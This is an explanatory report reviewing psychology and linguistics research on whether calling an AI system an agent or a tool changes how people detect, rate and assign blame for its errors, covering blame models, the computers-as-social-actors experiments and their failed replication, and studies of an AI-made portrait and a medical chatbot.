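# Does calling an AI system an agent or a tool change how its failures are judged?

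## Agent and tool descriptions, and the judgements they might change

People who judge an error by an artificial intelligence (AI) system often rely on someone else's description of what happened. An agent description presents the system as an actor that decides, tries or makes mistakes, while a tool description presents it as an instrument that people build and use. Psychologists have studied social responses to machines since the computers-as-social-actors experiments of the 1990s, and in 2026 an incident involving the AI companies OpenAI and Hugging Face led to a public dispute over the choice of words. This report asks how the wording affects whether people who check AI systems find an error, how serious they think it is, and whom they hold responsible.

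Whether AI is an agent or a tool is disputed, but a researcher can measure how readers react to each description without taking a side. The historian Yuval Harari has said that AI "is not a tool, it is an agent". Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, replied that an agent must act with forethought and intention, and that current machines cannot. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, use the term "agentic tool" for a system that pursues goals with some autonomy while people still set its objectives and limits, so the two labels may be compatible.

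### One error, two reports

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patient records, and a summary lists a dose of 50 milligrams when the record says 5. An agent description might read, "The assistant misread the patient's record and told the nurse to give 50 milligrams instead of 5." A tool description might read, "The summary the hospital's software generated for the nurse listed 50 milligrams instead of the 5 in the patient's record."

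The two reports give the same facts in different grammar, and Freire and colleagues explain why that could matter. In a sentence such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb puts the system in the role of a speaker, and readers may take the speaker to mean what it says. "Misread" works the same way. Someone reviewing the incident might picture a clerk and wonder why the clerk was careless. Given the tool description, the same reviewer might ask who configured the software and whether anyone tested it on doses. Or the reviewer might treat the two reports identically because both describe a tenfold overdose.

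### Four judgements that studies run together

The reviewer can make at least four different judgements about the dose.

Error detection is whether the reviewer notices the 50. It is measured by the share of real errors a reviewer finds and the number of false flags. A severity rating measures how bad the error is, regardless of who is at fault. Ten times the intended dose could kill with one drug and do little with another. Blame is how much criticism a particular party deserves. Responsibility allocation is how the fault is divided among the system, its developer, its deployer (here the hospital), its user (the nurse) and anyone else.

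Wording may change one of these judgements without changing another. In most experiments on AI and blame, participants read a vignette, a short written story that states the error, and then answer questions about fault. Because they do not have to find the error themselves, these experiments cannot show whether wording makes people better or worse at finding errors.

Severity and blame can differ for a different reason. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) separates evaluating an event ("this is bad") from evaluating an agent for its part in the event ("this is your fault"). A broken window is bad even if nobody broke it. The two judgements do interact, however. *Mental states* (Kupfer, 2026) recounts that people judge how wrong an act is mainly by what the actor wanted and believed, but blame the same reckless act more harshly when it happens to do severe harm. So a higher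 severity rating would probably increase blame, but more blame need not raise the severity rating.

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, measured both blame and perceived harm by giving 101 people a story about an AI system that showed violent videos to a small child. For half of them, the system was described as "Tony", a fun-loving guitar player with situational awareness. Those readers put more of the responsibility on the AI, but their ratings of the harm did not differ significantly from the others'. A sample this small could have missed a modest difference in perceived harm.

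Joo's studies also show that rating blame and dividing it among parties can give different results. In the Tony study, participants divided 100% of the responsibility among five parties. The human-like description raised the AI's share from 5.8% to 10.2% and lowered the company's from 29.5% to 23.2%, both differences barely significant on one-tailed tests. In an earlier study with 163 people, Joo had asked about each party on a separate seven-point scale. The AI's score rose from 2.36 to 3.03, and the company's also rose, though not significantly, from 5.63 to 6.04. The two studies used different stories, so the response format may not explain the whole difference. But when shares must total 100%, a larger share for the AI means a smaller share for at least one other party, so the company's share can fall even if people don't think better of it.

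### Who the evaluators are

An evaluator is anyone who judges a system's output or conduct, and which of the four judgements matters depends on the evaluator's job. Raters read outputs, often in large numbers, and give scores, labels or preferences between two answers. They mostly judge detection and severity. Red-teamers try to make a system fail before outsiders do, and they document each failure with an example and a written account. Auditors compare a system, and the organisation around it, with a standard or a law. They report what fell short and who has to fix it, so allocation is part of their work. A manager who signs off on an AI-written document is also an evaluator, as is an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' output.

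Red-teamers and auditors also write descriptions that other people then judge, and their wording may already reflect their own judgement. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, participants watched an event, described it in their own words and judged it. Those who thought the outcome was intentional more often used transitive verbs, as in "she broke it". A red-teamer who writes that a model "tried to conceal the file" may be recording a conclusion about the model, which the next reader may mistake for an observation.

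### Changing the words or changing the facts

Because descriptions and judgements can influence each other, the evidence has to come from randomised experiments. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, looked at records of trials at London's central criminal court from 1674 to 1913. Cases with the phrase "burned it" ended in a guilty verdict 77% of the time, and cases with "it burned" 57% of the time. The verb may have swayed the court, or witnesses may have said "burned it" when the defendant had done so.

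Fausey and Boroditsky wrote two accounts of a restaurant fire with the same nouns, verbs and adjectives. In the agentive account, Mrs. Smith "toppled the candle"; in the other, "the candle toppled". Among 236 students, those who read the agentive account blamed Mrs. Smith more (4.83 against 4.01 on a seven-point scale, about half a standard deviation) and wanted her to pay $935 of the $1,500 damage instead of $689. In a second study, students were also told how much blame an independent panel had assigned to her, and agentive wording still raised the payment by 26%. A third study, about a real incident in a televised performance, found the same effect even when people watched the video. Agentive wording increased the blame assigned to the performer it named, mostly by reducing the share assigned to chance, and did not change the blame assigned to the other people involved.

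That experiment varies only the description, while the event and the harm stay fixed. But Mrs. Smith is a person, and nobody doubts that people can be at fault. Shifting blame through wording is harder with an AI system, because many readers would not have considered it a candidate for blame at all. Petersen and Almor (2025) built the closest counterpart in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*. In their agent version, a medical chatbot "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure"; in their instrument version, the chatbot generated a recommendation for the same cure. Although the two versions are carefully matched, they differ in slightly more than the chatbot's status. The instrument version refers to "the company's data" where the agent version has "what it knew", which makes the company a little more visible.

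A role-change experiment varies what the system is said to have done. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) uses three versions of a story about a bank hack. In the first, a user tells an AI system to make money by hacking accounts. In the second, the user asks only for money, and the system decides to hack accounts to get it. In the third, the system chooses both the goal and the means. Someone who blames the user less in the second version than in the first has learned a relevant fact, that the user never asked for a crime.

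A gap between groups therefore means different things in the two designs. When the groups are given different facts about who chose what, those facts may justify different judgements, though people can also overreact to true facts. If the judgements differ even though the facts are identical, at least one group is responding to something other than the error, and for the purposes of evaluation that is a bias.

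In *The Psychology of Framing*, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) argue that framing effects are often a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. A reader of "the assistant misread the record" could reasonably infer that the writer knows the system and thinks it interprets records for itself. This is a good defence of the reader but a weaker one of the evaluation, because two competent reviewers would still score the same overdose differently depending on how the report's writer described the system.

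Many studies fall between the two designs. In Joo's human-like condition, the AI had a name and hobbies, which are decoration, but it was also described as able to "make intentional decisions". That is a claim about the system's abilities, and would be relevant to blame if true.

### The path model of blame

Malle and colleagues' path model may explain why wording could affect blame. They propose that people arrive at blame by answering a series of questions in order.

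1. Did something happen that violates a norm?
2. Did an agent, meaning a person or a group, cause it? If not, people may be angry or sad, but blame has no target.
3. Did the agent bring it about intentionally?
4. If so, what were the agent's reasons? Good reasons reduce blame and bad ones increase it.
5. If not, should the agent have prevented it (obligation), and could the agent have done so (capacity)? Blame for an accident requires both.

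The way an event is reported can settle some of these questions in advance. Malle and colleagues note that an outcome, such as a scratch on a car door, does not reveal whether an agent was involved. A behaviour does reveal this, so the observer can go straight to considering whether it was intentional. In this sense, "The summary listed 50 milligrams" describes an outcome, while "The assistant misread the record" describes a behaviour.

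The hospital case follows the model's unintentional branch, since nobody wanted the overdose. The hospital had an obligation to check its software and probably the capacity to do so. The nurse perhaps had both. To be a candidate for blame under the model, the assistant must also be able to understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them. Malle and colleagues meant this condition to exclude infants and people with certain illnesses. A reader who applies it strictly will not blame the software, however the sentence is worded. Agent wording can affect blame only to the extent that readers relax the condition or never consider it.

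Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned the model into yes-or-no questions about the victim, the user and the deployer, and put them to 199 mock jurors judging accidental harms involving generative AI. Once jurors could no longer blame the AI system, a party with more of the model's factors against it received at least as much fault as its counterpart in 84% of comparisons, compared with about 58% under random reshuffling. Parties with identical answers received similar fault only 37% of the time, compared with 27% by chance. The model therefore predicts which party gets more blame fairly well, but it poorly predicts how much each gets.

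Its ordering is also open to challenge. In *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a response to Malle and colleagues, Spellman argues that blame and causal reasoning may repeatedly influence each other. If so, a reviewer who already resents the software might, on reconsidering the failure, judge the software to be more of a cause.

### Mind perception

The condition about understanding norms leads to a second theory, about what kind of mind people see in a thing. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a sociable robot, on capacities such as feeling pain or making plans. The ratings fell along two dimensions, experience, which includes hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness, and agency, which includes self-control, memory, planning, communication and thought.

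Perceived agency and perceived experience go with different moral judgements. How much a character would deserve punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with its perceived agency and 0.22 with its perceived experience. Reluctance to harm the character correlated at 0.85 with experience and 0.26 with agency. People should then readily blame a system that seems to plan but not to feel, and have little reluctance to switch it off.

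The pattern is less consistent for AI systems. In Joo's first study, a survey of 180 people about five cases based on real incidents, perceived experience predicted the AI's share of responsibility more strongly than perceived agency did. Nguyen and colleagues found hardly any relation between the fault that mock jurors assigned to an AI system and either dimension (correlations of 0.12 and 0.11). However, the jurors rated the minds of AI systems they used in daily life, not the mind of the system in the story, which could hide a real link. Still, perceived mind seems to affect blame less than the 2007 correlations would suggest.

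"Agency" has three meanings in this literature. Gray and colleagues use it for a capacity that observers perceive, Carro and Lagnado for how far a system sets its own goals and means, and linguists for a grammatical role. An agent description certainly changes the grammar, but researchers have to check in each experiment whether it also changes the perceived capacity.

### Rival predictions

Put together, the theories give at least three predictions about agent wording, and they do not stand or fall together.

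Describing an AI system as an agent could lead people to blame the system more for its failures. The path model offers one explanation, since treating a failure as a behaviour implies that an agent caused it. Mind perception offers another, if a word like "misread" makes the software seem more capable of thought.

Calling a system an agent could draw blame away from people. *Rethinking personhood and agency* describes the worry that people may excuse a harmful outcome by saying that "the system decided". Freire and colleagues share the concern about responsibility. But the path model doesn't assume a fixed amount of blame, so the system could receive more without people receiving less. The model's obligation step could even increase the blame on people, because a hospital that hands decisions to something able to decide badly has taken on a duty to watch it. Studies would need a separate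 blame scale for each party to tell these possibilities apart.

The third prediction is that, before an error is found, reviewers may trust a system more and check it less if agent wording makes it seem intelligent. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then showed them an answer supposedly from ChatGPT and let them switch. People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more feeling took it slightly less often. The advice actually came from earlier participants. It was right about 62% of the time, no better than people's own first answers, and switching did not improve their accuracy.

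All of these participants read the same introduction to ChatGPT, so the study links perceived intelligence to trust but doesn't show whether wording changes perceived intelligence. A label could also have the opposite effect on checking. People expect occasional mistakes from a new colleague but not from a calculator, so a nurse who thinks of the summary as a colleague's work might be more likely to check the record and find the 5.

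## The computers-as-social-actors experiments

In the early 1990s Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, began placing people in situations that normally call for a social rule, but with a computer in place of the other person. Researchers call this approach CASA, after *Computers Are Social Actors*, a 1994 paper by Nass, Steuer and Tauber. The claim behind CASA is that people mindlessly apply social rules to computers, even though they know computers have no feelings or intentions.

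From the start, this research examined how people judge a computer's performance. Nass (1992) reported that they follow rules such as "praise of others is more valid than praise of self", so a computer's praise for its own work counted for less than its praise for another computer. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993) reported that computer-literate participants treated different voices as different agents, so even slight cues could affect how people responded.

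Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, extended the claim to television and other media, arguing that people respond to media much as they respond to real people and places. For their experiments, they took published findings about how people treat one another, replaced one of the people with a computer, and ran the studies again. They explain the results by evolution, arguing that people developed automatic social responses because, for most of human history, anything that behaved socially was a person. Machines can now trigger those responses. According to Reeves and Nass, people can still treat a computer as a tool, but this takes effort, and they tend not to do it when they are tired or busy. If so, a reviewer at the end of a long queue of outputs would be more open to social cues than one who had just started.

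The word "mindlessly" comes from the psychologist Ellen Langer, who used it to describe people acting on a familiar category without noticing information that should change their minds. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, applied it to a range of experiments in which people stereotyped computers by gender, were polite to them and returned their favours. They reject the explanation that participants anthropomorphised the computers, in the sense of sincerely believing they were like humans, noting that participants had denied believing this.

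If social responses do not depend on belief, a reviewer can truthfully say that an AI system has no mind and still judge it leniently, so asking reviewers what they believe may not reveal bias. The theory is also hard to test by interview, because a denial fits it as well as an admission would, so the evidence has to come from what people do.

### The politeness experiment

People tend to judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them about it than when a third party does. In *Are people polite to computers?*, Nass, Moon and Carney (1999) tested whether people are also kinder when a computer asks about its own performance. They recruited 30 Stanford undergraduates who were used to email and word processing, and each student went through four stages.

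1. Tutoring. The computer displayed 20 facts about American culture, such as the percentage of teenagers who kiss on the first date, and the student marked how much they already knew about each. The researchers said that the computer would choose facts to suit the student. In reality everyone saw the same facts in the same order.
2. Testing. The student answered 12 multiple-choice questions.
3. Scoring. The computer marked the same eight answers correct for everyone. It also displayed praise for its own tutoring, including the sentence "this computer performed extremely well".
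4. Rating. The student rated the tutoring and the scoring on a list of adjectives, including competent, helpful, accurate and fair. Ten students did this on the computer they had just used, ten on an identical computer elsewhere, and ten on paper.

The researchers kept the computer's humanlike features to a minimum. The screen showed only text, and the computer referred to itself as "this computer" and never as "I".

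Students who gave their ratings on the same computer were more positive than those who used a different one. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) lists the original averages on the combined index as 5.6 for the same computer and 4.5 for the different one. Which computer the students used accounted for an estimated 36% of the variation in ratings, a very large effect. Ratings on the same computer also varied less, with an average standard deviation per item of 2.0, compared with 2.5 on the different one. Nass, Moon and Carney had predicted this too, reasoning that polite answers vary less than honest ones. Ratings on paper were also less favourable and more varied than those on the same computer, and a second study of 30 people found the same pattern with computers that spoke.

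All the students had received the same tutoring, so the gap cannot reflect the quality of the tutoring. It is a bias in a general rating of performance. The study does not show whether polite raters also miss errors, because it included no errors for them to find. The test questions had no objectively correct answers, although the students believed they did.

Some readers objected that people were being polite to the programmer. Reeves and Nass, who describe a version with 22 participants, reply that nobody reported thinking about a programmer, and that people who had used two computers assumed the same person had programmed both. Politeness towards that person should have raised the ratings on both machines. All the participants had long experience with computers, and many wrote programs. None guessed that the study was about politeness, and when the researchers explained the prediction,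 all said they would never change an evaluation to be polite to a computer.

Reeves and Nass drew advice for product testing from this. They recommend collecting ratings on paper or on a second computer rather than on the one that has just demonstrated the product. An interviewer who has helped someone use the product is also a poor choice, because the user will want to be polite to the interviewer. They suggest that it is better still to show people two products and ask about the differences, since people making a comparison aren't thinking about how to be polite. Raters who choose the better of two chatbot answers already work this way.

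The experiment's weakness is its small sample. With ten people in a group, a few generous students can change the average a lot, and small studies that find very large effects often overstate them.

### Whether the computer is at fault

Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, studied judgements of fault rather than ratings of a computer's work. They interviewed 29 male computer science students at a Californian university for an hour and a half each to find out whether people who blame a computer mean it or are only using a figure of speech.

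Most of the students (79%) said that computers make decisions, and 45% said that computers have intentions. Every student who said that computers make decisions added that these differ from human decisions. These attributions of agency complicate the CASA picture, in which users know that computers have no intentions. The answers may also have come from a different kind of thinking, since the students were reflecting at length on what a decision is. Those who credited computers with intentions could give only vague reasons.

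The students then considered two failures, in which a computer system gave a cancer patient too much radiation and another rejected a qualified job applicant. Friedman and Millett varied the human role in each story. The system ran with no human intervention, a low-status employee such as a hospital orderly operated it, or an expert such as the attending physician oversaw it. About 21% of the students, roughly six people, consistently blamed the computer. The differences between the versions were not significant, but with so few people blaming the computer, the study had little chance of detecting any.

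When the students blamed the computer, 96% of their justifications cited its part in the events that led to harm, whereas 80% of their justifications for blaming people cited a failure to meet a reasonable standard, such as negligence. In terms of Malle and colleagues' path model, these students blamed the computer for causing the harm and people for failing to prevent it. "Blame" in a survey may therefore cover two judgements, and a higher blame score for an AI system doesn't necessarily mean people think it neglected a duty.

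The stories also attributed the harm to "computer error", which already suggests that the computer was at fault. Friedman and Millett did not test other wording, so their interviews cannot show how much this phrase affected the answers. They concluded that a system's design should make clear which human is responsible for the consequences of using it.

Those students were judging other people's accidents. Someone who has just failed at a task with a computer has a further motive to blame the machine. Psychologists use the term self-serving bias for people's tendency to take credit for success and attribute failure to others or to circumstances. In *Are Computers Scapegoats*, Moon and Nass (1998) asked when computer users would show this bias. They predicted that it would be weaker when the computer's "personality" resembled the user's, and that users with more control would attribute more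 of the outcome to themselves. CASA researchers give a computer a personality through its manner, for example by making its text more assertive. The personality prediction is therefore close to this report's question about wording, while the control prediction concerns a fact that ought to affect responsibility.

Later experiments have not found that people generally blame software for their own failures. Serenko and Cocosila (2004), in *An Exploratory Investigation of the Self Serving Biases of Interface Agent Users*, gave 30 students four short stories about the animated assistants in Microsoft Office. In two of them, the user consulted the assistant through a help menu, once successfully and once not. In the other two, the assistant popped up with a tip, which was useful in one story and unsuitable in the other. The students did not attribute significantly more responsibility to the user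 for successes than for failures. Serenko and Cocosila still concluded that people blame themselves after a failed search and blame the assistant after a bad tip. They based this on two differences that went in opposite directions, neither of which was statistically significant.

A larger experiment, with 202 Office users, gives that conclusion better support. *Are interface agents scapegoats?* (Serenko, 2007) again found no consistent self-serving bias, but did find that users blamed an assistant more for failure when it had more autonomy. Autonomy concerns what the software does, so this result belongs with the role-change experiments. It may be reasonable to blame an assistant for an interruption nobody requested.

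In *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022) sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a phone app, after encouraging all of them to think of it as an intelligent teammate. Afterwards, the researchers randomly told each student that they had ranked either first or 68th of 74 players. Losing did not significantly change how deliberately students thought the app had acted. Among less sociable students, losers attributed less intention to the app than winners did, the opposite of what scapegoating predicts. However, the sample was small, and thinking the app acted deliberately is not the same as blaming it. Because every student heard the teammate description, the study also cannot show whether that description affected their judgments.

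### A failed replication

Nobody directly repeated the politeness experiment for almost thirty years, partly because the theory attributed the response to human evolution, which meant that new technology should not change it. Heyselaar repeated it in 2022 at Radboud University in the Netherlands, using the original scripts, facts and adjectives. Of the 132 participants, 74 gave their ratings on the same computer and 58 on an identical one in a neighbouring room. Heyselaar left out the paper group because people may answer differently on paper for reasons unrelated to politeness.

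The effect was gone.

| | Original: same computer | Original: different computer | 2022: same computer | 2022: different computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating (combined index) | 5.6 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Average spread of an item (standard deviation) | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The 2022 groups differed by 0.03 of a standard deviation, in the opposite direction to the original effect. Groups of that size could miss a real difference of up to about a third of a standard deviation, but not one close to the size of the original. Either the original effect has largely disappeared, at least for desktop computers, or it was never as large as it appeared in the original study, which had only ten students per group.

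Heyselaar also suggests that participants may have been polite on both computers because people now assume that computers are connected. They may have thought the first computer would have access to ratings entered on the second. The averages are compatible with this, since both 2022 scores are close to the original same-computer score and not to the 4.5 from franker raters. But more generous raters would produce the same pattern, and comparing raw scores across thirty years and two countries provides weak evidence.

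People have treated two machines as one party in an earlier experiment. In the lecture slides *Social Aspects of Human-Technology Interaction*, Nass describes a computer that helped people with a web search and then requested help with a task of its own. Americans did more for the computer that had helped them than for another computer. Japanese participants at first made no such distinction, and a further test led Nass to conclude that a shared brand can mark computers as one group. Heyselaar's two machines were the same model. A rerun that told participants explicitly whether the computers were connected would help to show whether people had treated them as one party.

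Heyselaar's preferred explanation is that people respond socially to a new technology and stop as it becomes ordinary. In the early 1990s, even daily computer users mostly typed documents and email, so a computer that tutored them and commented on its own performance was strange. Heyselaar points to robot tutors that lost their advantage over ordinary teaching within three weeks, and to a chatbot "friend" that people liked less with every conversation. Earlier attempts to reproduce CASA effects also seem to fit. Researchers found the effects with a talking navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not with a text chatbot in 2003 or with robots in 2021.

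Researchers can too easily label a technology novel or familiar once they know the results. Heyselaar counts the chatbot of 2003 as no longer novel. More than twenty years later, *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) cites the failed replication but says CASA should still hold for chatbots because they "are still emerging". A proper test would classify devices as familiar or unfamiliar in advance, then run the same procedure on both at the same time. It would also have to separate a technology's age from each participant's experience with it.

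Work from 2026 has not settled whether the effect extends to current systems. *One size fits all?* (2026) adapted a test of social mindfulness, which measures whether people leave a real choice for whoever chooses next, and found that people were less considerate towards robots than towards humans. Changing the setting and the objects did not remove the gap. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* (2026) describes a revised theory in which people who often use media agents develop separate habits for dealing with them, and gradually use these in place of the habits they use with other people. On this theory, people could be social with a chatbot without treating it as they treat a colleague.

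None of these three works reruns the politeness experiment with a language model, although the design would transfer easily. Participants could use a chatbot and then rate it either in the same chat window or on an unconnected form. If the original finding holds for chatbots, ratings collected inside the conversation will be too high.

### Social cues and third-party descriptions

Nass, Moon and Carney changed where students gave their ratings but kept the description of the computer the same, so even a perfect replication would not show whether wording affects judgments. People who read an incident report also differ from those students, because they may never have used the system and the words they read were chosen by its developer or an auditor.

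The difference could even reverse the bias. Politeness makes people more lenient towards a computer when they answer questions about it on that same computer. A person who reads that an assistant "misread the record" has nobody to be polite to, and theories of blame predict that agent wording will, if anything, make that person harsher on the system. The claim that people treat computers as social actors is therefore too general to predict how they will judge an error, because people judge some social actors more harshly than others.

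Reeves and Nass did notice that people describe machines as agents. They recall researchers from an AI laboratory showing a one-legged hopping robot to computer specialists. The researchers said the robot could focus its attention, accept punishment and reward, and even had a personality, and nobody remarked on the psychological vocabulary. Reeves and Nass also mention an on-screen character that vanished because of a software bug. Users concluded that it was angry and had left, although no report had described the fault to them that way. Both are anecdotes, and neither has a comparison group that received a plainer account.

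A few experiments from this literature come closer to testing the effect of a label. In one that Nass and Moon review, people watched the same programmes on a television set labelled as either a specialist or a generalist, and thought the specialist set's content was better. The result shows that a label can change judgements of quality, but both labels described a piece of equipment, so it leaves open whether an agent label would have a similar effect.

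In Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), participants ranked items by their usefulness for desert survival, compared their ranking with a computer's, and could then revise it. Participants who were told that they and the computer were a team found it friendlier and more like themselves, and moved further towards its ranking. That response would be worrying in a reviewer whose job is to find errors. But the team members also wore a wristband in the team colour and expected to be evaluated jointly with the computer, so they had more reason to cooperate than the label alone would give them.

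Other experiments varied whether participants believed they were dealing with a person or a computer. In Shechtman and Horowitz's *Media Inequality in Conversation*, participants held a structured text conversation, and those who thought their partner was a person behaved differently from those who thought it was a computer. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that people made more effort to engage or appease an interviewer identified as human than one identified as a computer. These studies count against the strong claim that media equal real life, and they show that a description can change how people behave towards a conversation partner. However, "human" and "computer" are incompatible descriptions of the partner, whereas "agent" and "tool" can both describe something the reader knows to be software.

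The same lecture slides by Nass describe a study whose grammatical contrast is the closest to that between agent and tool. Callers bid in an auction by telephone, and the system either used personal pronouns such as "I" or avoided them with passive sentences, in a recorded human voice or a synthetic one. Nass concluded that people respond to consistency between the voice and the wording, that the effect extends to their behaviour, and that "there are consequences when machines claim agency". The claim of agency came from the system's own wording during use, and callers placed bids and rated the system's quality but had no error to judge.

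## An AI portrait and a medical chatbot: two experiments on wording

In October 2018, Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait produced with a machine-learning method called a generative adversarial network, for $432,500, more than 40 times its estimate. The sellers attributed agency to the machine. Christie's announced that the portrait "is not the product of a human mind", and Obvious, the Parisian art collective behind it, told reporters that "an artificial intelligence managed to create art".

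*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) used the sale to study how people assign credit and blame to an AI system and the people around it. Researchers had invented and refined the type of network behind the portrait, and Robbie Barrat, then 19, had published code that Obvious apparently reused with few changes. Obvious selected, printed and marketed the picture and kept all the money. Christie's also mentioned that contemporary artists already use AI "as a tool", so its publicity contained both descriptions.

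Epstein and colleagues wrote a story modelled on the sale for online participants to read. In the story, a crowd uploads photos to a website, a technologist called Timmy writes image software, an artist called Alice works with it, and a curator called Casey chooses one of the pictures and takes it to auction. The picture is a news scene with a ghost that is a composite of the people in the uploaded photos. Some participants read that the picture sold for $400,000, a record for its kind. The others read that it violated copyright, and that a court cancelled the sale and imposed a $400,000 fine.

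Participants rated how responsible each party was on a seven-point scale. They also divided the award or the fine among the four humans.

In the first study, all 127 participants read the same description of the software, a "creative AI algorithm" called ELIZA. They rated how smart ELIZA was and how much it felt, anticipated and planned what happened. Those who scored it above the median on these questions gave it an average responsibility rating of 4.75, and the rest gave it 3.03. The higher scorers also held the technologist and the crowd more responsible, and they held the artist no less responsible. This is only a correlation, and people who tend to pick high numbers on any scale would produce much of it.

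The second study, with 320 people, varied how it described the software. In the tool version, the software was ImageBrush, which "executes simple commands based on what the artist tells it to do". In the agent version, it was SARA, a neural network that "creatively plans and envisions new artworks" while an artist helps a little. Readers of the agent version saw the software as more humanlike. They held the AI (t = 2.59) and the technologist (t = 3.16) more responsible, and the artist less responsible (t = −3.38).

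A t value is the difference between two averages divided by the standard error of that difference, so it grows with the sample size as well as the effect. Assuming the two groups were about the same size, doubling t and dividing by the square root of 320 gives the difference between the averages in standard deviations.

| Party | Responsibility under the agent description | Award or fine under the agent description |
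|---|---|---|
| AI system | 0.29 higher | not applicable |
| Technologist | 0.35 higher | 0.49 higher |
| Artist | 0.38 lower | 0.60 lower |

These effects are modest. A difference of 0.29 means that if we picked one reader of each version at random, the reader of the agent version would give the AI a higher responsibility rating about 58% of the time. With no difference between the versions, the figure would be 50%.

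The effects on money are larger, but participants were dividing a fixed total, as in Joo's study, which used percentages. They could not give any of it to the AI, so any money they withheld from the artist had to go to another human.

Epstein and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0004 for the AI's responsibility, which does not match their t value of 2.59. That t value gives a p of about 0.005 on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. They may have mistakenly copied the p-value from the artist's result, where 0.0004 is correct. When they took into account whether the outcome was good or bad, the p for the AI was 0.007. The finding still holds, but the evidence for it is weaker than the printed p-value suggests.

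When the AI was described as humanlike, participants held the person who used the software less responsible and the person who built it more responsible. Epstein and colleagues had considered that the description might instead reduce the responsibility assigned to every human involved. They found no sign that the effect differed between the award and the fine, although detecting such a difference would take a much larger sample than detecting the effect itself.

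### Whether the software's role changed

The two versions of the story also describe different events. In the ImageBrush version, Alice visits the website, takes the photos of people and builds the ghost from them. In the SARA version, the software does all of this and Alice hardly appears. The copyright violation presumably lies in using those photos, so a reader who blames Alice less in the SARA version may simply have noticed that she didn't take them.

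Like the bank-hacking stories, in which either the user or the system chooses the means, the experiment therefore comes closer to changing the AI's role than to changing only the wording. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that their results could come from the AI's agent-like behaviour, from the anthropomorphic language, or from both.

In their first study, everyone read about the same events, and people who saw more of a mind in the AI did not hold the artist any less responsible. The artist's rating fell only in the study where the agent version left the artist with less to do. This suggests that the fall came mainly from the changed facts, though a correlation in a sample of 127 is not conclusive.

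The technologist's rating is harder to explain by role, because Timmy creates software "for people to use to make art" in both versions. His extra responsibility must come from what participants read about the software. Participants could still be responding sensibly to the facts, since building a system that plans pictures by itself is a bigger achievement than building a paintbrush program, and arguably brings a bigger duty to stop the system from copying people's photos.

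A cleaner experiment would need four stories, so that who takes the photos and how the story describes the software could vary separately. The fourth story, in which software acts on its own but is described as a tool, would be awkward to write because English sentences about what a program did tend to make the program the subject of an active verb. Linguists have reason to think that this position alone affects readers.

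### Grammatical agency

In "the boy broke the window", the boy is the grammatical agent, the party that performs the action of a transitive verb. Linguists have long argued that readers associate this position with desire, awareness and causation. A writer can leave out the agent ("the window broke") or make it something lifeless. Petersen and Almor illustrate the choice with an invented product, Scan AI. "Doctors saved many lives by using Scan AI" and "Scan AI saved many lives by enabling doctors to identify early-stage cancer" can describe the same events, but the agent is the doctors in the first sentence and Scan AI in the second.

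In the standard demonstration that wording affects blame, Fausey and Boroditsky described a restaurant fire by saying either that Mrs. Smith toppled the candle or that the candle toppled. According to Petersen and Almor, a 2022 replication with a plan published in advance found the effect again. *Probing the Cultural Constitution of Causal Cognition* describes cross-language research in which changing the wording shifted people's attention, for example from whoever caused an event to the object it affected. Such a shift could affect whether people catch errors, because a reviewer thinking about the assistant may look less closely at the dose.

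The effect also extends to things nobody regards as a person. Petersen and Almor cite experiments in which readers held radon gas or obesity more responsible for harm when the text made it the grammatical agent. Readers may briefly anthropomorphize the gas, treating it as if it had aims, or they may follow a simpler habit of treating the subject of an active sentence as the cause, without imagining a mind.

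AI is a good test case for choosing between these explanations because people already disagree about how humanlike it is. AI companies also routinely describe their systems as agents. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT in 2022, it used agent language to describe the system's errors, warning that "ChatGPT sometimes writes plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers".

### Dr. A.I.

Petersen and Almor recruited 157 students from psychology and linguistics classes at the University of South Carolina. Each student read one version of a story in which Dr. A.I., a language model made by the company Health A.I., recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. Several people who followed the advice went to hospital, and one died. The students rated how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were on a scale up to 100, rated their own experience with AI, and retold the story from memory.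 Petersen and Almor excluded 35 students who did not finish or badly misremembered the story, which left 122.

The events are the same in both versions, and so is who did what. Most of the changes are grammatical.

| Part of the story | Agent version | Instrument version |
|---|---|---|
| Who attracts attention | Dr. A.I. | Health A.I. |
| Purpose | Dr. A.I. "tried to provide" accurate advice | Dr. A.I. "was designed to provide" accurate advice |
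| Basis of the advice | "what it knew" | "the company's data" |
| The failure | Dr. A.I. "made an error" | a recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I." |

The chatbot experiment is much closer to a wording-only test than the portrait story, though some differences between its versions go beyond grammar. The word "error" appears only in the agent version, so students who read the instrument version had to infer from the hospital admissions that the recommendation was a mistake. "Tried" might also soften judgments of the system, since people usually forgive a failed attempt more readily than indifference.

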